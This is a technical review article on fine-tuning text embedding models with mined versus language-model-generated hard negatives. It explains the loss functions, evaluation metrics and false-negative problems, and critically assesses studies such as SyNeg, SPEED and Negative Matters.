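# Fine-tuning embedding models on synthetic hard negatives: gains, leakage and generalisation

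## How embedding models are trained and where negatives come from

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with related meanings should get vectors close together, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including search, clustering, text classification and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a language model to draw on.

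Developers usually build an embedding model by fine-tuning a general language model (training it further) on examples of texts that belong together and texts that do not, called negatives. The most useful are hard negatives, which look like a match for a query but are not. Developers have mostly found these by running a search system over a real collection of documents. Some now have a large language model write them instead, but whether this produces better embedding models is disputed.

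### From vectors to rankings

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two vectors point the same way. To search a collection, a system encodes the query as a vector, computes its similarity to the vector of every stored text, and returns the texts from most to least similar. Unlike keyword search, this method can match a query to a text that uses different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* whose answer is in a passage that uses the word "villain".

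A cross-encoder reads the query and one candidate text together and outputs a single relevance score. It tends to be more accurate than an encoder, but it has to run again for every pair. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) worked out that finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 would take a cross-encoder about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the graphics card they used. An encoder processes each sentence once and takes about five seconds. Search systems therefore use an encoder to pick a shortlist from the whole collection and a cross-encoder to re-order it.

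The standard score for a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Each relevant text in the top ten earns credit, and the credit shrinks with its rank *i*:

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible order}}$$

Here *rel* is 1 for a relevant text and 0 for any other, though some datasets use finer grades. If a query has one relevant text, the score is 1 when that text comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 below that. Many papers multiply the score by 100. A simpler metric, MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank), is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant text, or zero if none appears in the top ten.

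Most published scores come from two benchmark collections, BEIR and MTEB. BEIR has 18 retrieval datasets, with tasks that include answering Google questions from Wikipedia, answering finance questions, checking scientific claims and searching the COVID-19 literature. MTEB is broader. Its English part has 56 datasets over seven tasks: retrieval, reranking, classification, clustering, pair classification, summarisation and semantic textual similarity (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024, *NV-Retriever*). The retrieval task consists of 15 BEIR datasets, so a "BEIR score" and an "MTEB retrieval score" are often nearly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count more than 500 tasks and 250 languages in MTEB's multilingual extension, MMTEB.

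BEIR was originally designed to test encoders zero-shot, on datasets they were not trained on. But several BEIR datasets have training sets, and developers use them. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated encoders on 16 BEIR datasets, of which only seven were outside the training mix.

### Why training needs negatives

An encoder trained only to maximise the similarity of matching pairs could do so by giving every text the same vector. All similarities would then be 1, and the encoder couldn't rank any text above another. Negatives rule out this solution because training also pushes their vectors away from the query's.

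The smallest training example that does both is a triplet, made up of an anchor (often a query), a positive that matches it and a negative that does not. Reimers and Gurevych trained on triplets with the triplet loss:

$$\max\big(\lVert s_a-s_p\rVert-\lVert s_a-s_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

The three *s* terms are the vectors of the anchor, positive and negative, the double bars denote distance, and ε is a margin. The loss is zero when the negative is at least ε further from the anchor than the positive is, and the triplet then has no effect on the encoder.

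Triplets can also be used to test a model, by measuring how often it places the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative. This is called triplet accuracy, and guessing scores 50%. Reimers and Gurevych measured it on 222,957 triplets from Wikipedia, where the anchor and positive came from one section of an article and the negative from another section of the same article. In a triplet from the article about the broadcaster Alice Arnold, the anchor was about joining a BBC drama company, the positive was about media attention in 2012, and the negative was about amateur golf. Their best encoder scored 81%, compared with 65% for a plain average of word vectors.

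High triplet accuracy is much easier to achieve than a good ranking. An encoder that ranks the positive above a randomly chosen text 99% of the time would still rank about 100 texts above the positive in a collection of 10,000. For a query ranked this way, nDCG@10 would be zero.

Most current encoders use a different loss, InfoNCE, which sets the positive against many negatives at once. For a query *x*, a positive *y⁺* and *N* negatives, Zhang and colleagues write it as:

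$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here, *s* is the similarity function, usually cosine, and τ is the temperature, a small number that the developer sets. The fraction works like the probability that the encoder picks the positive from the candidates, and the loss is low when this probability is near 1.

The choice of negative strongly affects the loss. Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the positive has similarity 0.80 and one random negative has similarity 0.30. Dividing by the temperature gives exponents of 16 and 6, so the negative weighs e⁻¹⁰ as much as the positive. The loss is about 0.00005, which leaves the encoder almost nothing to learn from this example. Adding a hard negative at 0.75 raises the loss to about 0.31, because its exponent is 15 and its weight relative to the positive is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Roughly 8,100 random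 negatives at 0.30 would have the same effect.

How strongly training pushes a negative away depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to its similarity, which equals the negative's share of the denominator divided by the temperature. In the example, the hard negative has a share of about 27% and the random one about 0.003%, so the hard one receives nearly all of the correction. The gap is this large because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, the push on the hard negative would be only about 1.6 times the push on the random one.

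### Four sources of negatives

Negatives can be random, in-batch, mined or generated. The query "How many kilohertz in a megahertz" can illustrate all four. It comes from MS MARCO, a large dataset of real questions to the Bing search engine. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding et al., 2020) prints it with its labelled positive, a passage that gives the answer as 1,000. The mined example below also comes from that paper, and the generated one is made up for illustration.

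| Source | How the developer gets it | Example for the kilohertz query |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws any text from the collection | A passage on the meaning of yin and yang |
| In-batch | Reuses the positive of another query in the same training batch | A passage on the Thompson test for a torn Achilles tendon |
| Mined | Searches the collection and takes a high-ranking text without a positive label | A passage on megahertz and gigahertz as measures of processor speed |
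| Generated | Asks a language model to write a near miss | "AM stations give their frequency in kilohertz, FM stations in megahertz, which is the larger unit." |

Random negatives take no effort to find, but the model soon stops learning from them, as the arithmetic above shows. In-batch negatives are nearly as easy to distinguish from positives, but they can be used in bulk with almost no extra computation. If a batch holds 128 queries with one positive each, the encoder has already computed all 256 vectors, and comparing every query with every positive yields 127 negatives per query.

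Mining negatives requires a search system, and three kinds are common. BM25 is a keyword formula that scores a text by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. An encoder can also mine negatives, and it can be either a strong existing model or the model being trained. A cross-encoder is too slow to search a whole collection, so developers use it to rescore a faster system's results.

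Karpukhin and colleagues provided early evidence for mining negatives. When they trained with 31 in-batch negatives per question, the top five passages contained the answer for 52.1% of questions. Adding one BM25 negative per question raised this to 65.0%, and adding a second brought no further gain (64.5%). Combining in-batch and BM25 negatives seems to have mattered, since seven BM25 negatives per question with no in-batch negatives gave only 50.0%, little better than the 47.0% from seven random ones.

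Moreira and colleagues later compared sources of negatives directly by fine-tuning the same encoder several times on about 287,000 examples, each time with four negatives per question from a different source. The average nDCG@10 over three question-answering datasets was 0.500 with negatives from BM25, 0.525 with random ones, 0.549 with those from an encoder without supervised training, and 0.581 with those from a large encoder built on the Mistral 7B language model. They were surprised that BM25 did worse than random, which conflicts with the earlier result. One plausible reason is that Karpukhin and colleagues began from BERT, a general language model with no retrieval training, while Moreira and colleagues began from an encoder already trained on many text pairs, which perhaps had less to gain from negatives that share keywords with the question.

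In a more recent comparison, BM25 negatives do better than random and in-batch ones. *CrossQ* (2026) reports MRR@10 on MS MARCO of 0.352 with random negatives, 0.368 with in-batch ones, 0.378 to 0.381 with BM25 and 0.386 with negatives from a strong teacher model. It tests a method for compressing vectors, so the gaps may not be the same size in ordinary encoder training. Negatives from a strong model perform best in both comparisons, while BM25's ranking seems to depend on the set-up. Some developers combine several sources. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) describes a mix in which BM25 supplies 35% of the mined data and random choice 30%, alongside negatives from an eight-billion-parameter encoder.

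Developers don't have to search for negatives if a language model writes them. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes two main ways of using a language model to make training data. The model can write only the queries, which developers then match to real passages, or it can invent a task and write the query, the positive and the hard negative. Most developers generate this data once, before training starts. Wischounig et al. see no fundamental obstacle to generating negatives during training that target the encoder's current errors.

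### False negatives

A miner returns texts that look relevant, and some of them are. For the kilohertz query, the second-ranked passage in the search by Qu and colleagues answered the question by explaining that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz. But the passage had no positive label, so a naive miner would have made it a negative. Training on a false negative like this pushes the encoder away from a correct answer.

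False negatives, which are relevant passages treated as negatives, are common because labels are sparse. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages and on average 1.1 labelled positives per question. Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them to be relevant or highly relevant. Their encoder reached an MRR@10 of 33.3 (out of 100) without hard negatives. The score fell to 26.0 when they added top-ranked passages as negatives without checking them, and rose to 36.4 when a cross-encoder first removed likely false negatives.

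InfoNCE makes false negatives more harmful than their raw rate suggests. If the hard negative in the earlier example is replaced with a false negative that the encoder correctly scores at 0.85, above the labelled positive, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31 and the false negative makes up about 73% of the denominator. InfoNCE then applies the strongest correction to a pair the encoder had scored correctly.

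Later estimates of the rate vary, partly because they count different things:

- Moreira and colleagues counted individual negatives. With no filter, 38.8% of those mined for Natural Questions (the Google questions) and 47% of those for Stack Exchange were relevant, according to a language model that they used as a judge.
- Thakur and colleagues counted training queries with at least one false negative among their negatives, typically some 20 to 25 per query. The share was about 3% for a dataset of scientific papers, 6% for HotpotQA (questions that need two passages) and 33% for Natural Questions. For MS MARCO their text gives 56%, while the counts in their table work out at 67%.

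These judges make mistakes too. GPT-4o, the final judge for Thakur and colleagues, agreed with human assessors at a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It-marked a passage about a third magazine as relevant to a question asking which of two named magazines is a food magazine. The exact false-negative rates deserve little weight, but false negatives are almost certainly frequent in MS MARCO, since people who read the passages also found this.

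It might seem that a better search system would fix this. It tends to do the opposite, and Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives*, explain why. Annotators never read a whole collection. They read a small pool of texts that some basic search system has picked out, so a text gets a positive label only if it is relevant and also made it into the pool:

$$P(\text{labelled})=P(\text{in the pool})\times P(\text{relevant})$$

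Relevant texts that the basic system missed stay unlabelled. A similar miner will miss them too, so they do little harm. A stronger miner ranks them near the top, where developers look for hard negatives. Cai and colleagues call this pooling bias. In their test, one retriever beat BM25 by 15% at finding relevant passages, but a model trained on its negatives scored 9% lower on MRR@10 than one trained on negatives from BM25. That model was a cross-encoder that re-orders results, so the size of the effect may differ for embedding models.

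This result differs from that of Moreira and colleagues, who found that stronger miners gave better encoders, because they filtered out any candidate that scored above 95% of the positive's score. Negatives from their best miner gave an nDCG@10 of 0.586 with the filter and 0.541 without it. A stronger miner finds better hard negatives but also more false negatives, so whether it improves the encoder depends on how well the developer separates the two.

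*RRRA* (2025) points out that when an encoder mines its own negatives, harder negatives are also more likely to be false, and *ARHN* (2026) describes false negatives as a persistent source of noise. *ItColBERT* (2026), on an Italian search model, reports a cruder precaution, discarding the top five hits for every query before choosing negatives because those hits are often unlabelled positives.

### What generation might add

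The argument for generating negatives starts from the fact that mining can only return what the collection contains. If no passage mentions both kilohertz and megahertz without giving the conversion, mining cannot find one, but a language model can write one. *ItColBERT* offers some indirect support. Its developers mined 50,000 queries from a translated version of MS MARCO, on which the model was already strongest, and the new negatives brought no significant gain on any benchmark. They concluded that mining more of the same material does not work, but they suggested mining other real sources, such as encyclopaedia-style and long documents, rather than writing new text.

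The opposing view is that real passages make better negatives. An encoder in use has to rank texts that people wrote for their own purposes, so the near misses it has to reject are real ones. Qu and colleagues and Moreira and colleagues both got large gains from cleaning up mined negatives, which suggests that many collections already contain enough hard examples, but with the wrong labels. If so, the effort should go into selecting and checking existing passages.

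A third view is that generated negatives can help, but only after developers correct their side effects. A language model prompted to write a near miss may accidentally answer the query, which is another way to produce a false negative. Its text also has a recognisable style. If people wrote the positives and a model wrote the negatives, an encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect that style instead of relevance.

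These positions imply different results. If encoders are limited by texts missing from the collection, generated negatives should help most where the collection is small or narrow. If bad labels are the main problem, carefully checking mined passages should work at least as well as generating negatives with similar resources. If encoders learn stylistic cues, their gains should be larger on machine-written triplets than on a benchmark of human text.

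## The case for writing hard negatives with a language model

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits of mining that generated negatives should overcome, but reports that generating them naively often makes retrieval worse. The first limit, a familiar one, is that a collection may lack the right near miss. For the question "When did the Severn Bridge open?", a useful negative would be about the same bridge but give the wrong date, perhaps the year construction began. If the collection has only one passage on the bridge, the next-best hits will be about other bridges, and an encoder can reject those by name without learning anything about dates.

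They also object that a miner picks passages by score, not purpose, and the score may be high because of shared words or a broadly similar topic. A developer who wants an encoder to pay attention to dates can't use BM25 to find passages that are right in every respect except the date, but can prompt a language model to write them. Finally, better miners return more false negatives, whereas a model told to leave out the answer should in principle produce a text without it. *SyNeg* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same case and adds that some queries have few near misses in any collection, and that paying people to write them is impractical for large datasets.

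Generating kinds of passage that a collection lacks helps only if the encoder will also search collections that contain them, or if training on invented near misses helps it rank real ones. An encoder that searches only the original collection never has to reject a kind of passage that isn't there. The argument that generated negatives are written on purpose to be wrong looks stronger, because it holds even in a large collection. Whether generation avoids false negatives depends on how well language models follow the instruction to write a wrong passage, which they often fail to do.

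### Whole triplets from GPT-4

Most later work copies its recipe from *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The best encoders of the time were trained in several stages, starting with up to billions of loosely matched text pairs from the web. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft replaced this with a single short stage on data that GPT-4 had largely written.

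Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in two steps. In the first, it listed about 20 retrieval tasks at a time, such as finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker. In the second, GPT-4 was given one of these tasks in a new session and generated a query, a relevant document and a hard negative that "only appears relevant to the query". To vary this second prompt, a script randomly set the language, the length of the query and documents, and how clearly the query was worded. In one resulting triplet, the query is about how to use Microsoft Power BI for data analysis, the positive is a Power BI tutorial and the negative is an Excel tutorial. They also tried asking for the task and the texts in a single prompt, but the results were less varied.

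Some of the tasks were classification rather than search. In these, the query is a long text, the "documents" are labels, and the hard negative is a wrong label. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), which reproduced the recipe with open models, gives a triplet in which the query describes a data breach, the positive is "high risk" and the negative is "medium risk".

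The full set had 500,000 triplets in 93 languages, with about 150,000 different task descriptions. GPT-3.5 wrote a quarter of it and GPT-4 the rest. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on several mixtures:

| Training data | MTEB average (56 datasets) | Retrieval only (15 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO only | 62.7 | 54.4 |
| Generated triplets only | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| Generated triplets and MS MARCO | 64.5 | 52.2 |
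| Generated triplets and 13 public datasets | 66.6 | 56.9 |

An average of 63.1 without any labelled data was impressive, since the best earlier encoder in the comparison scored 64.2. However, adding generated triplets to MS MARCO lowered the retrieval score by 2.2 points, even though it raised the overall average by 1.8. Classification accounts for about 1.4 points of that overall gain, because it makes up 12 of the 56 datasets and rose by 6.7 points.

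The results from Wang and colleagues are good evidence that generated data can make an encoder more versatile, but they don't isolate the effect of the hard negatives. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, queries, positives and negatives together, and Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison encoder on the same tasks, queries and positives with negatives from another source.

### Faults in the written negatives

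Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linq-Embed-Mistral Technical Report*, used the same method with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the output. Some negatives included an explanation of why they were irrelevant, which reveals the label. Others partly or fully answered the query. In tasks that match short texts with short texts, or long with long, some negatives repeated the positive word for word. Among sentence pairs, some positives were worse matches than the negatives. Errors of both kinds were more common in languages other than English.

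To deal with bad generated negatives, Choi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with worked examples and used another encoder to filter the output. For retrieval data, they also used a second method, in which GPT-4 Turbo still supplied varied topics but they mined the negatives from the top 100 results instead of generating them.

Their encoder scored 60.2 on MTEB retrieval, the highest on the leaderboard in May 2024. The model they started from, which Wang and colleagues had trained on their full mixture, scored 56.9. They credit better synthetic data for the improvement, but they also filtered the positives and re-mined the negatives in the human-labelled datasets, added a dataset of scientific papers and changed the order of the training tasks. They say that choosing negatives from ranks 30 to 100 of a teacher model's results had a large effect. Better mining could therefore account for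 as much of the 3.3-point gain as better generation.

The GritLM paper offers some support for generated negatives. Its encoder got much better results from GPT-4 triplets than from MEDI, an older training collection. After inspecting samples, the researchers credited GPT-4's hard negatives and the variety of its tasks. Inspecting samples can suggest this explanation, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the negatives.

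### Cheaper generators

GPT-4 was expensive in 2024, and the triplets contain long documents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Little Giants*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to do the writing, using less than a tenth as many calls to GPT models as Wang and colleagues. Their pipeline, SPEED, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists tasks on topics drawn from a large web directory, then writes 25,000 example triplets. Fine-tuning on these gives a "junior" generator.
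2. The junior generator writes several triplets for each prompt, and GPT-4 picks the best and the worst. Training on 10,000 of these preferences gives a "senior" generator.
3. GPT-4 corrects another 10,000 of the junior generator's outputs, and a second small model learns from the corrections how to revise triplets.
4. The senior generator writes 920,000 triplets and the second model revises them.

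Chen and colleagues remark that hard negatives are particularly difficult for small models to write. The standard Llama 3 chat model, with no further training, did produce worse data. An encoder trained on 230,000 of its triplets averaged 61.0 on MTEB, compared with 62.2 for the same number from GPT-4o and 63.2 for the same number from SPEED. Skipping both the preference training and the revision step lowered SPEED's score by 0.6 points. Increasing the number of triplets from 230,000 to 920,000 raised it by only 0.2, to 63.4. The encoder that Wang and colleagues trained on generated data alone scored 63.1.

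The choice of generator matters less when the training data also include human-labelled examples. With labelled data, SPEED scored 66.5 and the original GPT-4 recipe 66.6. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* reports a similarly small difference between generators of two sizes. One version of Mistral 7B averaged 65.4 when trained on public data alone. Adding about 480,000 triplets from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average to 66.6, and adding a similar number from a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 66.9. The smaller model's data cost a fifth as much as the larger model's, and less than a fiftieth of what GPT-4o would have cost.

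Price is therefore no longer much of an objection, but quality may be. The same work includes a sample from the smaller model in which the task is to find arguments against the psychological benefits of meditation, yet the positive praises meditation throughout. One sample is too little to estimate the error rate, but an encoder trained on this triplet learns to return the opposite of what the user asked for.

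None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the negatives either. SPEED changes every part of the triplet at once, and some of the "generated" triplets in the reproduction have mined negatives.

### Graded negatives, from easy to hard

A generator can also control how hard a negative is. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 write four negatives for each query in a single response, ordered from most to least similar to the query. Writing them together lets the model compare them, which should be easier than hitting an absolute level of difficulty.

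In their example, the query is for the Latin name of sodium, which is natrium. The hardest negative gives kalium, which is the Latin name of potassium. The next gives a made-up chemical formula, "Sod". The third gives the Latin name of hydrogen, and the easiest is about sodium in cooking. As a check, Pan and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between queries and negatives with an encoder that had not been trained on the generated texts. The average fell from 0.881 for the hardest level to 0.793 for the easiest, so the levels were in the right order on average.

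The first two sodium negatives are on topic and answer the question, but their answers are false. A search engine's collection seldom contains such passages, which is the reason to generate them. But an encoder can rank them below the positive only if it has learned some chemistry, so these triplets train fact-checking as much as relevance.

During training, the encoder sees the easiest negatives in the first quarter of the steps and moves up one level each quarter. Pan and colleagues compared this order with three alternatives on a subset of MTEB:

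- With the reverse order, from hard to easy, the encoder did worse.
- With a random order, its scores fluctuated during training and ended lower.
- With a single level throughout, the two middle levels did better than the easiest or the hardest, but none matched the easy-to-hard order.

These ablations support mixing difficulty levels and putting the hardest texts last. They don't test whether generated negatives work better than mined ones, because every run used generated negatives.

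Pan and colleagues also report an oddly high temperature of 1 in their loss. At that value, a negative at 0.881 is pushed away only about 9% more strongly than one at 0.793. At the 0.02 that Wang and colleagues used, the ratio would be about 81 to 1. If the printed value is right, the loss barely distinguishes the four levels, and the benefit of the ordering needs some other explanation.

Their headline result is an MTEB average of 64.5 with generated data alone, 1.4 points above Wang and colleagues for the same number of generated tokens. But they also started from a newer version of Mistral 7B, let it read text in both directions and changed how it combines word vectors into one. In a separate test on public data, the last change scored 0.9 points higher than the method Wang and colleagues used. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* got 2.3 points more from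 the newer base model than from the older one with the same public data. The negatives may have contributed, but these changes could explain the whole gap.

A better test is to compare their own encoders trained with and without generated data. When they added generated triplets to the public retrieval datasets and replaced the negatives in those datasets with generated ones, the overall MTEB average rose from 65.9 to 67.0, but the average of the 15 retrieval scores stayed at 57.5. Scores rose on FiQA (finance questions) and ClimateFEVER (claims about climate change) and fell on HotpotQA and SciFact (scientific claims).

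### SyNeg: generating only the negatives

SyNeg addresses the question more directly, because Li and colleagues kept the real queries and positives of five BEIR datasets and had GPT-4o write only the negatives. The prompt casts GPT-4o as an expert in the dataset's field, shows it a query with its positive and requests three hard negatives. It has three main parts:

- A definition. Each negative must share keywords or topics with the positive, seem to address the query at first glance, and "subtly" diverge so that it doesn't meet the user's need. It must also be plausible and accurate, which rules out texts like the kalium one.
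- Attributes. A script fills in the field, the reading level and the length relative to the positive. For SciFact it chooses among nine fields, from virology to healthcare policy.
- A reasoning step. Before writing the negatives, GPT-4o has to explain how it will get from the query and positive to each of them.

In the FiQA example, the query is why someone should choose a business checking account over a personal one. One negative explains how to open a business account. It is a good hard negative because it is close to the topic but gives no reason to want a business account, and a search might well miss it.

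Other examples are worse. For a SciFact claim linking the gene DGKK to hypospadias, a birth defect, all three negatives state outright that they don't address the link, which is the self-explanation fault that Choi and colleagues found. The HotpotQA question asks what the University of Cape Town and Queen's University have in common. The labelled positive describes Cape Town as a public research university, and the first "negative" describes Queen's as one too. HotpotQA questions need two passages, so this "negative" appears to supply the missing half of the answer. The prompt's definition and reasoning step didn't prevent a false negative even in an example that Li and colleagues chose to print.

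The other half of the method is how the negatives enter training. Li and colleagues describe direct mixing, which puts generated and retrieved negatives in separate training examples. Their own method instead gives each query one generated negative and takes the rest from a search. This can make a large difference under InfoNCE. Suppose a generated negative is as similar to the query as the positive is, at 0.80, and the temperature is 0.05. If it is the only negative, it makes up half of the InfoNCE denominator. With seven retrieved passages at 0.75 beside it, its share falls to about 22% and theirs totals 56%, so most of the negatives' influence on training comes from real text.

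Li and colleagues tested this with BGE-large, a strong public encoder. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100:

| Version of BGE-large | SciFact | FiQA | Quora | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 72.4 | 45.0 | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| Random negatives | 79.8 | 39.5 | 86.7 | 69.9 |
| Negatives mined by BGE | 81.1 | 42.8 | 88.8 | 70.9 |
| Generated negatives only | 77.6 | 41.3 | 85.0 | not reported |
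| Direct mixing | 81.1 | 41.7 | 87.3 | not reported |
| Per-query mixing (SyNeg) | 82.4 | 48.2 | 89.3 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning on generated negatives alone made the encoder worse on FiQA and Quora, and direct mixing did little better. Per-query mixing gave the best score on all four datasets. Li and colleagues think that generated negatives are too hard to learn from by themselves and that mixing them with retrieved ones steadies training. On SciFact, they found that gradient variance in the first epoch was about 18% lower with per-query mixing. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* argues nearly the opposite, that generated negatives soon become too easy because encoders learn to detect their style.

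### Weighing SyNeg's results

Li and colleagues report that tuning BGE-large with SyNeg on five datasets, including MS MARCO, raises its average score on them by 3.0 points compared with no such tuning. Most of the gain comes from SciFact, where the score rises by 10.0 points. But tuning on SciFact with random negatives gives 7.4 of those points, so most of the improvement there comes from training on SciFact's data at all.

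Against negatives mined by BGE, which are a fairer comparison, SyNeg gains 5.4 points on FiQA, 4.1 on HotpotQA, 1.3 on SciFact and 0.5 on Quora. The two large gains are on the datasets where the mined baseline scored below the untuned encoder. A developer whose model fell from 74.1 to 70.9 after fine-tuning would conclude that the training had gone wrong and discard the result.

False negatives could explain some of this, since Li and colleagues describe no filter for the passages that BGE mined, and Moreira and colleagues found that a filter can determine whether a strong miner helps. But random negatives, which are rarely false, lowered both scores even further. All six baselines, including two more elaborate ways of choosing mined negatives, scored below the untuned encoder on FiQA and HotpotQA, which suggests a problem with the training set-up. Li and colleagues trained for five epochs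 in batches of only four, which leaves few in-batch negatives. They also tuned the temperature for SyNeg on SciFact and report no similar search for the baselines.

On SciFact and Quora, where mining did work, SyNeg was only slightly better. The best mined baseline on both was SimANS, which picks passages that score close to the positive. SimANS scored 82.2 on SciFact and 89.1 on Quora, and SyNeg beat it by 0.2 on each. SciFact has 300 test queries, so a model's score would fall by more than 0.2 if the answer to one query dropped from first place to outside the top ten.

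The prompt ablation raises a similar doubt. Removing the attributes cut the FiQA score from 48.2 to 44.7, and Li and colleagues say attributes make the negatives more diverse. For FiQA, though, the attributes hardly vary. The only field is finance, the only reading level is postgraduate, and the two options for length are "approximately the same as" and "nearly the same as" the positive. Asking for postgraduate-level text may itself help, or FiQA scores in this set-up may vary by several points between runs, which would make the main FiQA result unreliable too. Repeated runs would show whether the scores vary that much, but Li and colleagues report only one score per setting.

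*When Hard Negatives Hurt*, which shares two authors with SyNeg, later tested the same prompt. A simple mixture of generated and mined negatives beat mined negatives alone on only one of four datasets.

#### The proof

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that generated negatives must help. Let φ be the rank of the highest-ranked negative in the training set for a query, and |D⁺| the number of positives. They give a lower bound on the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over queries:

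$$\inf \text{MRR}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{\phi-|D^+|}\right]$$

The bound makes sense for mined negatives. Suppose a query has one positive, its highest-ranked negative is fifth in the collection, and training has put the positive above that negative. The positive is then fourth at worst, so its reciprocal rank is at least 1/4. A harder negative ranks nearer the top and so gives a higher bound. According to the argument, generated negatives are harder still, so adding them lowers φ and raises the bound.

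A generated text isn't in the collection, so it has no rank there. Counting the real passages that score above it gives it one, and the inequality then holds. The main problem is that the inequality needs the ranks after training. If the encoder learns to score generated texts below 50,000 real passages, perhaps by their style, the bound guarantees only that the positive is among the first 50,000. Mined negatives also fall in rank during training, but each one that falls is a real passage that no longer competes with the positive. When a generated text falls, users see no difference unless the encoder has learned something that also applies to real passages, and the proof doesn't show that it has.

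A high rank alone doesn't make a text a good negative. If it did, the argument would also justify using false negatives. Few texts rank higher than a copy of the positive, so labelling a copy as a negative would make φ as small as possible. But training could never put the positive above its copy, so the condition behind the bound would fail.

### Translation and product matching

Generated hard negatives should be most likely to help where near misses follow a clear pattern but rarely occur in the data. Translation seems to be such a case. An encoder that matches sentences across languages should reject a translation with one wrong number or name, but a collection of correct translations will contain few such errors.

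The evidence so far is discouraging. Choi and colleagues found false negatives to be especially common in translation, because GPT-4 Turbo's "wrong" translation was often another correct one, so they had to filter the output with a second encoder. Wang and colleagues included generated translation triplets in their training data, and their encoder matched the best earlier one on four widely spoken languages (98.9 against 98.8). Over 112 languages it scored 70.1, behind 81.1 for LaBSE, an older encoder built for translation. They attribute the lower score to Mistral's mostly English training, which is plausible, but neither score isolates the effect of the negatives.

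Product matching means deciding whether two shop listings describe the same item. *LLM-Guided Hard Negative Mining for Structured Product Data Matching* reports that, on a benchmark of computer listings, encoders trained with in-batch negatives returned a correct top result for only about 4.5% of queries. Neither ten times more data nor longer training helped. The proposed remedy, LLM-HN, uses GPT-4o-mini to create hard negatives by altering real listings in four ways: similar-sounding names, swapped components, abbreviations and broader distractors. Swapped components worked best, with a 4:1 ratio of generated negatives and GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step before writing. Generating the negatives cost less than $1.50.

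With a tenth of the labelled data, this put the correct listing first for 4.39% of queries, no better than the 4.5% it was meant to improve on. On a separate test set, the figure was 13.29%, but the abstract gives no baseline for it. The correct listing was in the top five for 55% of queries. If its rank within the top five were random, it would come first for about 11% of queries, so something else seems to be systematically ranked above it. A flaw in the evaluation that better negatives wouldn't fix, such as each query retrieving its own listing, could produce this pattern.

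Products are also a doubtful example of a field where mining finds few hard negatives. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a related benchmark, WDC-Products, as full of different products whose descriptions are nearly identical except for details such as version number or capacity, so component-swap negatives already exist there. *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com* (2026) describes a different use of a language model. The model reads the catalogue and lists the attributes that matter in each of 373 categories, such as solid wood or veneer for furniture. It also labels relevance, but the hard negatives come from structured mining. This gives the developer some control over what each negative tests, which was the strongest argument for generation, without inventing any products.

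### What developers of leading encoders report

Training on generated data is now common. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) describes the MTEB leaderboard as largely dominated by encoders trained on at least some synthetic data. But a language model may not have written their hard negatives. The synthetic data may include only the queries, and *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses mined and random negatives.

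Developers who use generated negatives rarely measure what the negatives add. Choi and colleagues changed the mined data when they added generated negatives, Chen and colleagues varied the generator but not the source of the negatives, and Pan and colleagues varied only the order and difficulty of the negatives. SyNeg makes the right comparison, keeping the queries and positives the same throughout, but its baselines are weak.

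Google's encoder Gecko combines queries written by a language model with hard negatives chosen from real passages. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the model writes a task and a query for a real passage, then ranks similar real passages. The top-ranked passage becomes the positive, replacing the original about 15% of the time, and the 20th neighbour becomes the hard negative. Among the encoders that Pan and colleagues list as trained only on synthetic data, Gecko has the highest retrieval score, 53.2, compared with 51.2 for their own and 46.9 for the original GPT-4 recipe. Gecko trained on 6.6 million examples, many times more than the others, which may explain its lead. But it is also much smaller, with about one billion parameters to their seven, and is the only one of the three whose documents all come from a real collection.

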